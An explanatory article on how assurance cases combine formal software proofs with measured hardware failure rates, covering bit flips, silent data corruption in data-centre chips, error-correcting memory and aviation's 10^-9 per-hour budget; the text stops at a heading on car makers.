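# Combining formal proofs with hardware failure rates in assurance arguments

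## What does a proof about software leave unsaid about the chip that runs it?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program meets a written specification. People write the specification in a precise logical language, people or software tools construct the proof, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step. A proof covers every input the program might receive, whereas testing can examine only some of them. Engineers use the method on operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code, mostly where a mistake could kill people or expose secrets.

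A program runs on a processor, and a processor is a physical object. Its parts wear out, its designers may have made mistakes, and a person with access to it can alter it. Engineers describe wear with failure rates. A proof has no such rate, since a checker either accepts it or doesn't. An argument that a whole machine is safe has to combine both kinds of claim.

### The missing half of "this program is correct"

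A verification result shows that a program meets its specification if the hardware behaves as modelled. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) give an unusually thorough example in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. They verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system of 6,657 lines, using AI agents to write the proofs. Their theorem is about the exact bytes that the computer loads at start-up, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct. It implies that when a user types "echo hello world", the machine can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors.

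The machine in this theorem is a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer. (RISC-V is an open standard that defines the instructions a processor must carry out.) The model includes several processor cores, interrupts, a disk and sudden power cuts. But a read from memory always returns a value that the start-up image or a later write put there, so the theorem doesn't cover bits that flip by themselves.

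A system's trusted computing base is everything it relies on that the verification does not cover. According to *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), there will always be one, because no proof about a real-world artifact is complete in itself. For xv6, it includes the official RISC-V processor model and the models of memory and devices that Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote. For the cryptographic code in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), it includes the compiler and descriptions of processor instructions that the researchers transcribed from hardware vendors' documents. The xv6 proof took 102 days and less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers. As proofs about software become this cheap, more of the remaining doubt concerns what they assume.

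The processor model that a proof relies on can be wrong. While proving xv6 correct, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official processor model that let one core revive a memory mapping another core had just cancelled. They also ran 77 small test programs on their own model and on three reference implementations, one of them a real chip, the JH7110, and found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless. One discrepancy was that the JH7110 kept executing old instructions after a program had overwritten them, until it reached a special instruction that refreshes its instruction cache. Their model now allows for this, but they say such tests do not cover every case.

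A conditional theorem can also be true but empty, because a conditional is true whenever its condition is false. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019) found that some assumptions in the main theorem of CakeML, a verified compiler, contradicted one another about the alignment of memory addresses, so the theorem, taken literally, applied to no machine. The fix was easy, but nobody had noticed the problem until the team tried to show that an actual processor design satisfied the assumptions.

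Some proposals for AI also make guarantees conditional. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes an approach in which a system would come with a proof, or a proven bound on its chance of failure, relative to a "world model", a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. The guarantee then depends on the accuracy of that description, which covers much more than a chip.

### Carrying the proof down into the circuit

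One remedy is to verify the processor as well. Lööw and colleagues did this for Silver, a simple processor of their own. They proved that its description in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, correctly implements its instruction set, and they joined this result to the compiler's proof. For a word-counting program, this gives a single theorem connecting the definition of a word count to the logic of the circuit. The theorem removes the need to trust the operating system and the instruction-set model, but not the need to trust the commercial tool that turns Verilog into a chip configuration, the configurable chip itself, or the separate memory chip.

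In *Granite*, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) proved that their processor's timing does not leak secrets. The proof assumes that an abstract model of memory and a 200-line translation into Verilog are correct, and it does not cover attacks that measure power consumption or involve physical access.

More work could shorten these lists but not empty them. Cohn explained why in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, after working on Viper, a microprocessor that British defence researchers designed for safety-critical uses. A material device, she wrote, "can only be observed and measured; it cannot be verified." Verification relates one model to another, and no proof can establish that the lower model matches the silicon. For example, she found errors in the formal models of Viper that the manufactured chips did not have. In her first formal description of the circuit, she had swapped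 the names of two lines, and she derived plausible-looking results from it before an unsystematic inspection revealed the mistake. Her proofs also assumed that nobody reset the machine in the middle of an instruction. Such assumptions are explicit in the formal statement, as the "if" part of an implication. Viper's advertising omitted them and referred to "a proof that the chip conforms to" the specification.

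In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification was impossible in principle. As Paulson (2025) recounts in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, his reason was that a program sits in the memory of a physical computer, so nothing people prove about it in the abstract can be guaranteed of its execution. The premise is right, but it shows only that some uncertainty remains, which is equally true of a stress calculation for a bridge. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, remarks that most people in the field already knew of the hazards Fetzer listed. Rushby proposes quantifying the uncertainty and reducing it until it is in keeping with the risk that the system's owners accept.

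### Three ways for the hardware assumption to fail

The operating-system kernel seL4 has one of the best-known correctness proofs. *What the Proofs Assume*, published by seL4's developers, states that the proof assumes the hardware has not been tampered with, works as the formal model predicts, and runs within its operating conditions. If a cosmic ray changes the memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply. Three different kinds of problem can break this assumption.

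Random hardware failures are physical faults that occur unpredictably. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, defines them in terms of hardware degradation. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, found this definition incomplete, giving the example of stray radiation that changes a bit in memory. This event, called a single event upset, leaves the bit wrong but the chip undamaged. Car makers count it as random. Marchese and Grosse, in *Formal Fault Propagation Analysis that Scales to Modern Automotive SoCs*, list it beside permanent faults such as a wire stuck at zero by wear.

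Design bugs cause systematic failures, which come from mistakes in requirements or design. A processor that mishandles one rare combination of instructions will mishandle it every time, in every copy. Rushby describes such failures as certain to occur whenever circumstances activate the fault. The line between systematic and random failure is partly a matter of convention. According to Marchese and Grosse, the car industry's standard counts even manufacturing defects as systematic, although a defect may affect only some copies of a chip.

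Deliberate tampering is the remaining kind. Someone alters the chip before delivery, swaps it, or disturbs it while it runs.

Only random failure has an obvious rate. Nobody can predict when a given chip will fail, but the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* notes that the rate may be predictable, which allows probabilistic calculation. An engineer can estimate the rate by running thousands of identical chips and dividing the number of failures by the total hours the chips ran.

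For a design bug, the same count would instead measure how often inputs trigger the bug. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that systematic failures can be treated statistically, contrary to a common inference, since the inputs that trigger them may arrive at random. That is correct, but the resulting rate depends on both the bug and the stream of inputs. A new program on the same chip therefore needs a new estimate, and the count leaves out any bug that nobody has found and no test has triggered. With tampering, an attacker chooses the inputs, the moment and the target, and reacts to whatever defence is in place, so a long record without attacks is weak evidence about the next year.

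### Assurance cases and their units

Safety engineers combine such considerations in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Rushby writes that an assurance case consists of claims about which losses the system must avoid and how rare they must be, evidence about the system and how people built it, and an argument from the evidence to the claims. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give "no more than once in a million demands" as a typical meaning of "rare".

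As a running example, consider a complex controller, perhaps a neural network, that operates dangerous equipment and about which nobody can prove much. A separate monitor, a small program on its own processor, reads a few sensors and cuts the power when a reading crosses a fixed limit. The monitor is simple enough to verify. The usual form of theorem is that if its processor behaves as modelled, every reading beyond the limits leads to a shutdown command. Aircraft and nuclear plants have long used this type of arrangement. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it for AI, arguing that assurance of the whole system can then rest on only weak assumptions about the AI component. A monitor can also shut down equipment that was in no danger, but this is usually less serious than failing to shut it down when necessary.

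Since the monitor is idle most of the time, the natural measure of its reliability is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails when called on to act. For equipment that works continuously, engineers use a failure rate per hour instead. Chip makers state this rate in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one failure per billion device-hours. A chip rated at 100 FIT therefore fails at a rate of 10^-7 per hour, and a thousand such chips running continuously would together produce about one failure every fourteen months.

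The pfd depends on both the failure rate and the time between tests. Suppose the monitor breaks down silently at a small constant rate λ, and technicians test and repair it every T hours. The chance that it is broken is close to zero just after a test, rises to about λT just before the next one, and averages about λT/2. This average covers only failures that leave the monitor unable to respond. As *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out, the time a device spends out of action differs from the chance that a working device responds wrongly, and a complete pfd has to include both.

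Probabilities of this kind mix two sorts of uncertainty, which Rushby distinguishes using a coin. Even if the chance of heads is known exactly, nobody can predict the next toss. This uncertainty is aleatory, meaning that it comes from chance in the world and no amount of study removes it. The coin may also be biased, which leaves doubt about the chance of heads itself. This doubt is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a gap in the assessor's knowledge, and many tosses will shrink it. For the monitor's processor, uncertainty about when a particle will strike is aleatory, while uncertainty about whether 100 FIT was the right figure is epistemic. Doubt about a finished proof is almost wholly epistemic, because the proof is already either sound or flawed.

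### The basic inequality

Let W be the event that the proof or the specification is wrong, and A the event that a hardware assumption fails during the period of interest. The probability of harm is then at most the probability of W, plus the probability of A, plus the probability that harm occurs although the proof, the specification and the hardware assumptions all hold:

P(harm) ≤ P(W) + P(A) + P(harm and not W and not A)

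Any harmful outcome involves a wrong proof or specification, a failed hardware assumption, or neither. Adding the probabilities of these three cases counts some outcomes twice, such as those in which the proof was wrong and the chip also failed, so the sum may be too high but cannot be too low. This is called the union bound, and it is useful here because it does not require the events to be independent. Multiplying the probabilities would give a much smaller number, but that is valid only if the events are independent, and a rushed design team may get both the specification and the choice of chip wrong.

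For the monitor, W includes a limit set too high. A includes a flipped bit in the memory word that holds the limit, a design bug in the comparison circuit, and an intruder who has replaced the processor. The last term covers, for example, a shutdown command sent correctly to a stuck power switch.

This bound is safe but pessimistic because it counts every broken assumption as harmful, even though a flipped bit in a word that the monitor never reads again has no effect. Rushby does the same for software alone, bounding the chance that a program fails by its probability of imperfection, the chance that it contains any fault. An assessor can tighten the bound, but must then also estimate how often a fault would matter.

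The terms must also refer to the same exposure, whether one demand, one hour or a whole service life. P(A) grows with the hours of operation, while P(W) stays the same because a wrong specification is wrong from the first day and in every copy.

This mathematics is undisputed, and the later difficulties all lie in estimating the terms. Because the bound is a sum of probabilities, it cannot fall below P(A), even if a proof brings P(W) close to zero. P(A) has to come from measurements of chips.

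## How often do chips fail at random, and how well is the rate known?

Engineers understand flipped bits better than any other hardware failure. They know the physical cause and can produce flips on demand in a laboratory, so they can estimate how often flips should occur in ordinary use. It is much harder to estimate how many chips have hidden defects, and since 2021 the operators of large data centres have reported more of them than expected.

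### From a particle to a wrong answer

*When Single Event Upset Meets Deep Neural Networks* (2019) attributes most upsets at ground level to alpha particles from the chip's packaging and neutrons from cosmic rays. Manufacturers can reduce the alpha particles by choosing purer packaging, but shielding does little against neutrons because they pass through most materials.

A charged particle crossing a transistor knocks electrons loose and leaves a narrow track of free charge. A neutron has no charge, but it can strike a silicon nucleus, whose fragments leave the track. The electric field in the transistor then stretches along the track like a funnel and collects the charge nearby, as *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) describes. This charge, plus more that arrives by diffusion, produces a brief pulse of current. The pulse can cause an error only if it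 delivers more than a critical charge. *A Survey of fault models and fault tolerance methods* (2022) reports that the error rate depends exponentially on this threshold, so modest changes in a circuit can change the rate greatly.

In a memory cell, a large enough pulse flips the stored bit, which then stays wrong until something overwrites it. In the logic between memory cells, the pulse is a brief glitch called a single event transient, which does lasting harm only if a storage element captures it at a clock tick. It may fade on the way (electrical masking), arrive between ticks (timing masking), or reach a gate whose other input already determines the output (logical masking). A program can also mask an error, for instance by overwriting a wrong value before using it.

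*Evaluating Hardware Reliability in the Presence of Soft Errors* (Xue, 2024) sorts the outcomes into no effect, silent data corruption (a wrong result with no error signal), crash and hang. Suppose the monitor in the running example stores a temperature limit of 90 degrees as the eight-bit number 01011010. If a particle flips the first bit, the limit becomes 218, and the monitor reports temperatures well above 90 degrees as safe. A crash would be safer, because a simple timer can detect that a program has stopped. Xue also found pairs of upsets that cause a failure together although neither has any effect alone, so engineers cannot always add up the effects of single upsets.

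### Measuring a rate that is too low to wait for

If a batch of chips runs for T device-hours without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 3/T at 95% confidence, because e^(−λT) falls to 5% when λT is about 3. Showing that the rate is at most 100 FIT this way takes 30 million device-hours, or a thousand chips running for almost three and a half years.

Researchers get results sooner by placing a chip in a particle beam. In *Trikarenos* (2024), Rogenmoser, Wiese and colleagues tested their own small RISC-V chip at two facilities, one of which can deliver over a billion protons per square centimetre per second. By comparison, *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) gives the natural flux in New York City, the usual reference point, as 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour.

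The researchers count errors and divide by the fluence, the number of particles that crossed each square centimetre. The result is the cross-section σ, an area that represents how large a target the circuit presents. If Φ is the natural flux per square centimetre per hour, then

errors per hour = σ × Φ

For the Trikarenos chip, σ was at most 1.09 × 10^-14 cm² per bit of memory. The chip has 2,555,904 such bits, so at New York's flux it would have about 3.6 × 10^-7 upsets per hour, or 360 FIT. That is one flipped bit every three centuries for one chip, or about nine a day across a million chips.

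Both factors carry some error. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* reports error rates for a single K40 GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that most AI systems run on) that spent over fifteen hours in a neutron beam. For integer addition, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate ran from 29% below the estimate to 42% above it. For a comparison instruction, it ran from 69% below to 261% above, so the upper end was nearly twelve times the lower. Most of the monitor's work is comparing a reading with a limit. Estimates from simulation alone are riskier. *A Survey of fault models and fault tolerance methods* cites simulations that predicted a newer transistor shape would reduce errors by a factor of fifteen, whereas beam tests of real circuits showed a reduction by a factor of 1.5 to 4, although the two comparisons used different baselines.

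The flux depends on the chip's altitude and latitude. *Neutron induced strike* (2016) gives a rule of thumb that it rises fivefold for every 5,000 feet, up to a peak at 12 to 15 km. This can hold only near the ground, because compounding it to 35,000 feet would give a factor of nearly 80,000, whereas avionics engineers normally use a few hundred. The flux is lower near the equator than near the poles because the Earth's magnetic field turns away more cosmic rays there.

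The flux also varies with time, so a yearly average doesn't show short peaks. A solar storm in November 2025 raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level. According to *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, upsets in aircraft memory could have reached about 60 per hour per gigabyte at the storm's peak.

### What error-correcting memory leaves exposed

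An error-correcting code (ECC) adds extra bits to each word so that hardware can repair small errors. The Trikarenos chip stores each 32-bit word as 39 bits, enough to correct any one flipped bit and detect any two. A circuit called a scrubber also reads through the memory continuously to repair single errors before a second one occurs in the same word. This protection corrected every fault in the protected memory during the beam tests.

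This is more than enough for independent upsets. At the rate above, the chance that two separate particles hit the same word within a year is below one in ten billion for the whole memory, even without scrubbing. The main weakness is a single particle that flips several neighbouring cells at once. *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025) warns that such upsets can undermine the code, and they become more common as transistors shrink.

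ECC also can't detect that a number was already wrong when it reached memory. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes how this happens on Nvidia's H100 GPU. A particle strikes the circuits that multiply and add, and one bit of the sum flips. These circuits have no ECC, so the hardware stores the wrong sum with a valid code. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports that most of the silent errors in a proton-beam test of a TPU, Google's AI accelerator, came from logic and on-chip memory. ECC coverage of registers and caches varies by design. The K40 has ECC on both, while the registers inside the Trikarenos cores have none.

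To protect against faults, Trikarenos has three identical cores that run the same instructions in step, and a voting circuit takes the majority of their outputs. The beam results imply that, at New York's flux, the voters would correct about 0.4 FIT of errors and less than 0.07 FIT would get past all the protection. In simulation, the chip handled every fault that the researchers injected into the cores. But 0.9% of the faults they injected across the whole chip caused a failure, since the voters, the peripherals and the connections between components have no backup.

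Checking that a chip is still running gives much weaker protection. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026), an image classifier in a proton beam gave 39 consecutive images the same label while running at its normal pace, and its health monitors showed nothing unusual.

### Cores that compute wrongly

Beam tests usually start with healthy chips, so they cannot show how many chips have defects. That evidence came from data centres. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google was finding a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines, which seemed healthy but occasionally gave wrong results. The suspected causes were smaller transistors, more complex designs, and the difficulty of testing for rare cases and for ageing. Meta reported hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines.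 One machine sometimes computed a file's size as zero, which caused a database to lose files.

Neither company gave exact figures, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, which covers more than a million processors at Alibaba Cloud. Over 32 months, they ran 633 test programs on the processors before deployment and periodically afterwards. They found 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000, and the manufacturer confirmed the faults. The share ranged from 0.08 to 9.3 per 10,000 across nine chip designs, and newer designs did no better. The true share is probably higher, because the engineers also found faulty processors that the tests had missed.

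*SiliFuzz* (2021) calls these faults electrical defects, to distinguish them from design bugs, which every copy of a chip shares. The car industry's standard counts electrical defects as systematic, but the errors they cause can come and go as unpredictably as those caused by particle strikes.

Meta (2025) contrasts one silent-corruption fault per thousand devices with one per million for traditional soft errors, which particles cause. Gizopoulos, a computer architect writing in Computer Architecture Today, points out that "1 in 1000" is a share of chips, not an error rate, because it doesn't specify a time period. Converting it to errors per hour would require knowing how often each defective chip uses the affected circuit and how often the defect is active. Nobody has measured this across a fleet, and silent errors by definition leave no record to count.

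### What large AI training runs add

Training a large AI model partly avoids this problem, because thousands of GPUs work in step for weeks and engineers investigate what stops them. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) classified 678 interruptions of a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the GPU's processor, was the largest single cause, at 23%. Silent corruption and other numerical errors accounted for 5.5%.

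*RangeGuard* (2026) cites 72 interruptions from uncorrectable memory errors during 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training on 16,384 GPUs. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's report of a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs, with roughly 1.4% of failures due to silent corruption. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that checks selected calculations during training. It found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance.

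Dividing each count by the GPU-hours behind it gives these rough rates:

| Event | Scale | FIT per GPU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any interruption | 32,000 GPUs | 12,000 | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Any failure | 100,000 GPUs | 33,000 | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 16,384 GPUs | 3,400 | *RangeGuard* |
| Silent corruption noticed | 16,000 GPUs | 300 | Zheng and colleagues |
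| Silent or numerical error noticed | 32,000 GPUs | 650 | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Silent corruption confirmed | 35 million GPU-hours | 500 | Lei and colleagues |

Assuming eight GPUs per server, as in the conversions for 32,000 GPUs, simple scaling predicts an interruption every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, whereas Salpekar and colleagues estimate one every 18 minutes. So even within one company, scaling up the rate from one cluster does not reliably predict the rate for a larger one.

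The estimates of silent corruption come from different companies and methods, yet they agree to within about a factor of two, which is closer than one might expect. But they include only corruption that somebody detected. Only three of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues found caused a visible training failure, so the other fifteen might have gone unnoticed without the detector.

Reports disagree about which component is least reliable. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on the Delta supercomputer and found GPU memory over 30 times more reliable than other GPU hardware. In Meta's run, however, memory was the leading cause of interruptions. Reported error rates also differ between types of memory. *RangeGuard* quotes 0.07 errors per device per month for ordinary server memory at ByteDance and 35, or 500 times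 as many, for an older generation of high-bandwidth memory at Huawei.

### Why a constant rate does not fit

If a chip has a constant failure rate λ, it survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). Its chance of failing in the next hour doesn't depend on its age, and one error doesn't make another from the same chip more likely. Errors caused by particle strikes fit this model fairly well, but errors caused by defects in a chip do not.

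These errors recur on the same hardware. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 of their silent or numerical interruptions to seven hosts. If the interruptions had struck at random among about 4,000 servers, they would nearly always have hit 36 or 37 different ones. In the ByteDance study by Lei and colleagues, every confirmed incident recurred on the same device, seconds to days later.

The errors also depend on the data. Zheng and colleagues took 23 defective GPUs and replayed the work that had first raised an alarm. Some GPUs went wrong on every replay, others as rarely as once in a hundred million. One multiplied matrices incorrectly only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. At Alibaba, a given processor's errors on a given test tended to hit the same bit positions, whereas models based on radiation often give every bit the same chance of flipping. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*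 (2026) simulated faults in individual gates of a GPU and found that single-bit flips were a minority.

In six of the 27 faulty processors that Wang and colleagues studied closely, errors became exponentially more frequent as temperature rose. One processor failed a certain test only above 59°C, which is within its normal temperature range, and days of testing below that temperature produced no errors. Another had a bad core that failed only when neighbouring cores were busy, because they shared a cooler with the bad core and warmed it up.

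Some defects appear with age. Zheng and colleagues detected a quarter of their cases before deployment and 40% only around a year after it, whereas Alibaba caught 90% of its faulty processors before they entered service. The kind of chip, the workload or the quality of the tests could explain the difference, and Zheng and colleagues' sample of 23 GPUs is small. In both fleets, some chips passed their first tests but later turned out to be faulty.

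It is therefore more accurate to divide the physical part of P(A) in two:

P(physical fault) ≤ λt + q

Here λt covers events that arrive at a steady rate, and q is the probability that this particular chip has or develops a defect. Alibaba's periodic tests found 0.348 faulty processors per 10,000 in service, which suggests a q of about 3.5 × 10^-5. For a chip rated at 100 FIT, λt is 10^-7 over one hour and about 9 × 10^-4 over a year, so q is about 350 times larger than λt over an hour and about 25 times smaller over a year.

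Defects also make the formula λT/2 for the monitor's pfd inaccurate, because it assumes that each periodic test finds every fault. Meta runs one set of tests across its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days and a quicker set within days, but says they cover only part of the range of hardware faults. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta's own screening of AMD GPUs, which has the GPUs in a server repeat the same work and vote on the answer, catches more than twice as much silent corruption as the vendor's tool. At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues found that synthetic tests missed over 60% of defective GPUs. In the study by Lei and colleagues, the vendor's diagnostics caught two of eight faulty machines, though all eight had already passed one round of screening, so their faults were presumably harder to detect.

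Repeating the real job with the real data worked best. This is easier for a small monitor than for a training run, because the monitor's program is short and its owner can run it on many readings. But the dangerous readings matter most and seldom occur in normal operation, so a defect that affects only those values could stay hidden until an emergency.

### The range for one chip

Defensible failure rates for a single processor span many orders of magnitude. A small chip with protected memory and three voting cores might suffer less than 0.1 FIT from particles at sea level, while the same chip with unprotected memory might suffer several hundred. Both rates would be a few hundred times higher at cruising altitude. Defective processors fail far more often. Alibaba's faulty processors made between 0.01 and several hundred errors a minute under the tests that exposed them, and even the lowest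 rate is 600 million FIT. A fleet average falls somewhere between the rates for healthy and defective chips, so it is a poor estimate for almost any single chip.

Engineers have measured the cross-sections, the interruptions and the share of chips that failed particular tests. They extrapolate when they apply a beam result to another altitude or program, or a fleet's record to a new chip design. Alibaba's figures suggest that a change of design alone could alter the share of defective chips a hundredfold. Engineers have to use judgement to estimate how many errors no test has caught. These fleets all consist of data-centre hardware, so using their records to set q for a small safety controller also means extrapolating to a different kind of chip.

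## How do aviation, car makers and nuclear regulators budget hardware risk beside software?

For decades, regulators have approved machines that combine electronics and software without any way to measure both in the same unit. They usually set a numerical limit for random hardware failures and require software to follow development rules that become stricter as the possible harm increases. Civil aviation does this most explicitly, and its best-known limit is 10^-9 per flight hour.

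### Where 10^-9 comes from

In aviation, a catastrophic failure is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Regulators require such failures to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects one during the entire life of all aircraft of a given type. Rushby shows how to turn this phrase into a number. Suppose a type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about 10^7 hours. If engineers find ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems, there are 100 of these failure conditions to share the allowance:

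1 / (10^7 hours × 100 failure conditions) = 10^-9 per hour

If all 100 conditions reached their limit, the expected number of catastrophes over the life of the fleet would be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%. For a type with 1,000 aircraft, the expected number would be ten. The promise of no catastrophes therefore holds only if most conditions stay well below the limit.

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance for makers of airliners, traces the same figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s and gives a different derivation. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave 10^-7 per hour for all systems together. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that there were at most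 100 catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share, 10^-9 per hour. Both derivations therefore depend on an assumed round number of conditions.

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept its numerical limits since, reasoning that aircraft certified this way have been acceptably safe. It treats the limits as aids to engineering judgement, not as targets for the accident rate. A calculated result of up to three times the limit can still count as "on the order of" 10^-9.

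Chip makers call a rate of 10^-9 failures per hour 1 FIT, so a chip rated at 100 FIT fails a hundred times too often. Even the small chip with three voting cores from the previous section might not be good enough at cruising altitude. Designers have to reach 10^-9 per hour by combining parts so that a catastrophe requires several failures at once.

### Dividing the figure among hardware parts

Engineers calculate the probability of a catastrophic condition with a fault tree. They put the condition at the top and work down through its possible causes until they reach failures of individual parts. They add the probabilities when any one of several causes would be enough, and multiply them when all the causes must occur together and are independent. The tree also gives them a list of the smallest combinations of failures that would produce the condition.

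The FAA gives a worked example for a flight of 2.5 hours. One of its seven failure combinations pairs an active failure with a latent one, which can stay hidden until the next maintenance check. The active failure has a rate of 10^-7 per hour, so its probability is 2.5 × 10^-7 per flight. The latent failure has a rate (λ) of 4 × 10^-6 per hour and can persist for 1,000 hours (T). The example uses λT, which is 4 × 10^-3, rather than the average, λT/2. The product of the two probabilities is 10^-9 per flight. Adding the other six combinations brings the total to about 2.2 × 10^-9 per flight, or 0.9 × 10^-9 per flight hour, which is just inside the limit.

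The design in the example is still unacceptable. When two failures are enough for a catastrophe and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight, the probability of the hidden failure must not exceed 1 in 1,000. Here it is 4 in 1,000. Once the hidden failure has happened, the remaining risk must also be no more than about 10^-5 per flight hour, and other combinations in the example exceed this limit. These rules prevent a designer from using one very low estimate to compensate for a high one.

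Engineers must also assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. They can exempt a failure only if any knowledgeable person would agree that it would not happen, and they may not use probabilistic methods to make that case. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) gave the regulation behind this guidance its present form and standardised the criteria for such assessments.

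The rates in a fault tree have the weaknesses described in the previous section. The FAA asks for constant failure rates that apply after early defects have shown up and before parts wear out. It concedes that component data are not usually precise enough for accurate estimates. A processor that miscalculates only above 59°C, like the one at Alibaba, does not have a constant failure rate.

### What software and chip designs receive instead

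The numbers in a fault tree apply only to causes the FAA calls "statistically controllable". The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the mistakes of pilots and mechanics. For complex systems, it addresses mistakes in requirements, design and implementation through development assurance, a set of planned activities for preventing and finding errors. Each function receives a development assurance level based on the worst effect its failure could have, and the software and electronics that carry it out receive levels in turn.

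Four industry documents cover this work in civil aviation. SAE International publishes two of them. *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), usually called ARP4754B, covers the aircraft and its systems. *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), or ARP4761A, covers safety analysis, including fault trees. Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* notes that the new edition has an appendix on assigning development assurance levels to functions and to individual items. Below the two SAE documents, DO-178C covers software and DO-254 covers complex electronic hardware, such as custom chips.

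A custom chip therefore enters the safety argument twice. Its physical failure rate goes into the fault tree, while its design, which may contain bugs, has an assurance level under DO-254 but no failure probability. Complex commercial processors, whose makers rarely share their design records, need separate rules. Neither part of the argument includes tampering, because ARP4761A does not cover security threats. Random failure, design bugs and tampering can each make a hardware assumption false, but only random failure receives part of the 10^-9 budget.

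For software, DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, was explicit. In a passage that Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, quote, it warned that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet, as Rushby sets out:

| Worst effect of failure | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B |
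|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10^-3 | D | 28 |
| Major | 10^-5 | C | 57 |
| Hazardous | 10^-7 | B | 65 |
| Catastrophic | 10^-9 | A | 66 |

The limits in the second column apply to the failure condition as a whole. The extra objective at Level A concerns how thoroughly tests exercise the code. Level B tests must make every decision in the program evaluate to both true and false, and Level A tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

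Levels can also depend on the architecture. Rushby cites a suggestion in ARP4754 that a Level A system can consist of a complex channel at Level C and a monitor at Level A, provided that anything coordinating them is also at Level A. The running example uses this arrangement.

### What a proof may replace

DO-178C appeared in late 2011 with a supplement, DO-333, that allows formal verification to replace some tests. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) explains that tests normally come with a coverage analysis, which looks for code that no test has exercised. Such an analysis makes no sense for a proof, so DO-333 replaces it with four other activities. Developers must show that they have proved every requirement and justified every assumption. They must check that the requirements specify an output for every input, and that the outputs depend only on the inputs that the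 designers intended. Finally, they must look for code that serves no requirement, using reviews or other non-formal analysis. These activities cannot reveal every missing requirement.

Airbus earned certification credit for proofs before DO-333 existed. Its engineers used unit proof on parts of the critical software of the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport. For each function, an engineer wrote down in logic what must be true before it runs and what must be true afterwards. A theorem prover then checked the function's source code against these statements. DO-178B made no provision for this method, so Airbus worked with the certification authorities to have it accepted as an alternative to unit tests, which check functions one at a time.

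Moy and Ledinot also describe the evidence that linked these proofs to the machine. Airbus analysed the compiler's object code to make sure that properties proved for the source code still held. It ran integration tests that covered timing and other hardware-related properties, and used formal tools to calculate the finished programs' maximum running time and stack memory use. This evidence concerns working hardware and includes no processor failure rates. Those rates belong in the aircraft's fault trees and would be the same if Airbus had used only tests.

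The proofs therefore earned credit as a substitute for one kind of test, but they did not reduce any probability in the safety assessment. Airbus benefited because the method took less effort overall than unit testing, particularly when engineers later changed the software. *Testing or Formal Verification* puts the cost of verification at up to seven times that of all other development work, so reducing that effort is a considerable incentive.

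Integration tests on the target computer remain necessary in other projects too. An article in Military Embedded Systems describes how users of SPARK, a programming language designed for proof, can run these tests twice, once with the logical statements compiled as runtime checks and once without them. If the outputs match, the checks have probably not affected how the compiler translated the rest of the code. Boeing and Rockwell Collins prepared NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* because developers and certifiers were expected to need more guidance than DO-333 itself provides.

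### How car makers count faults

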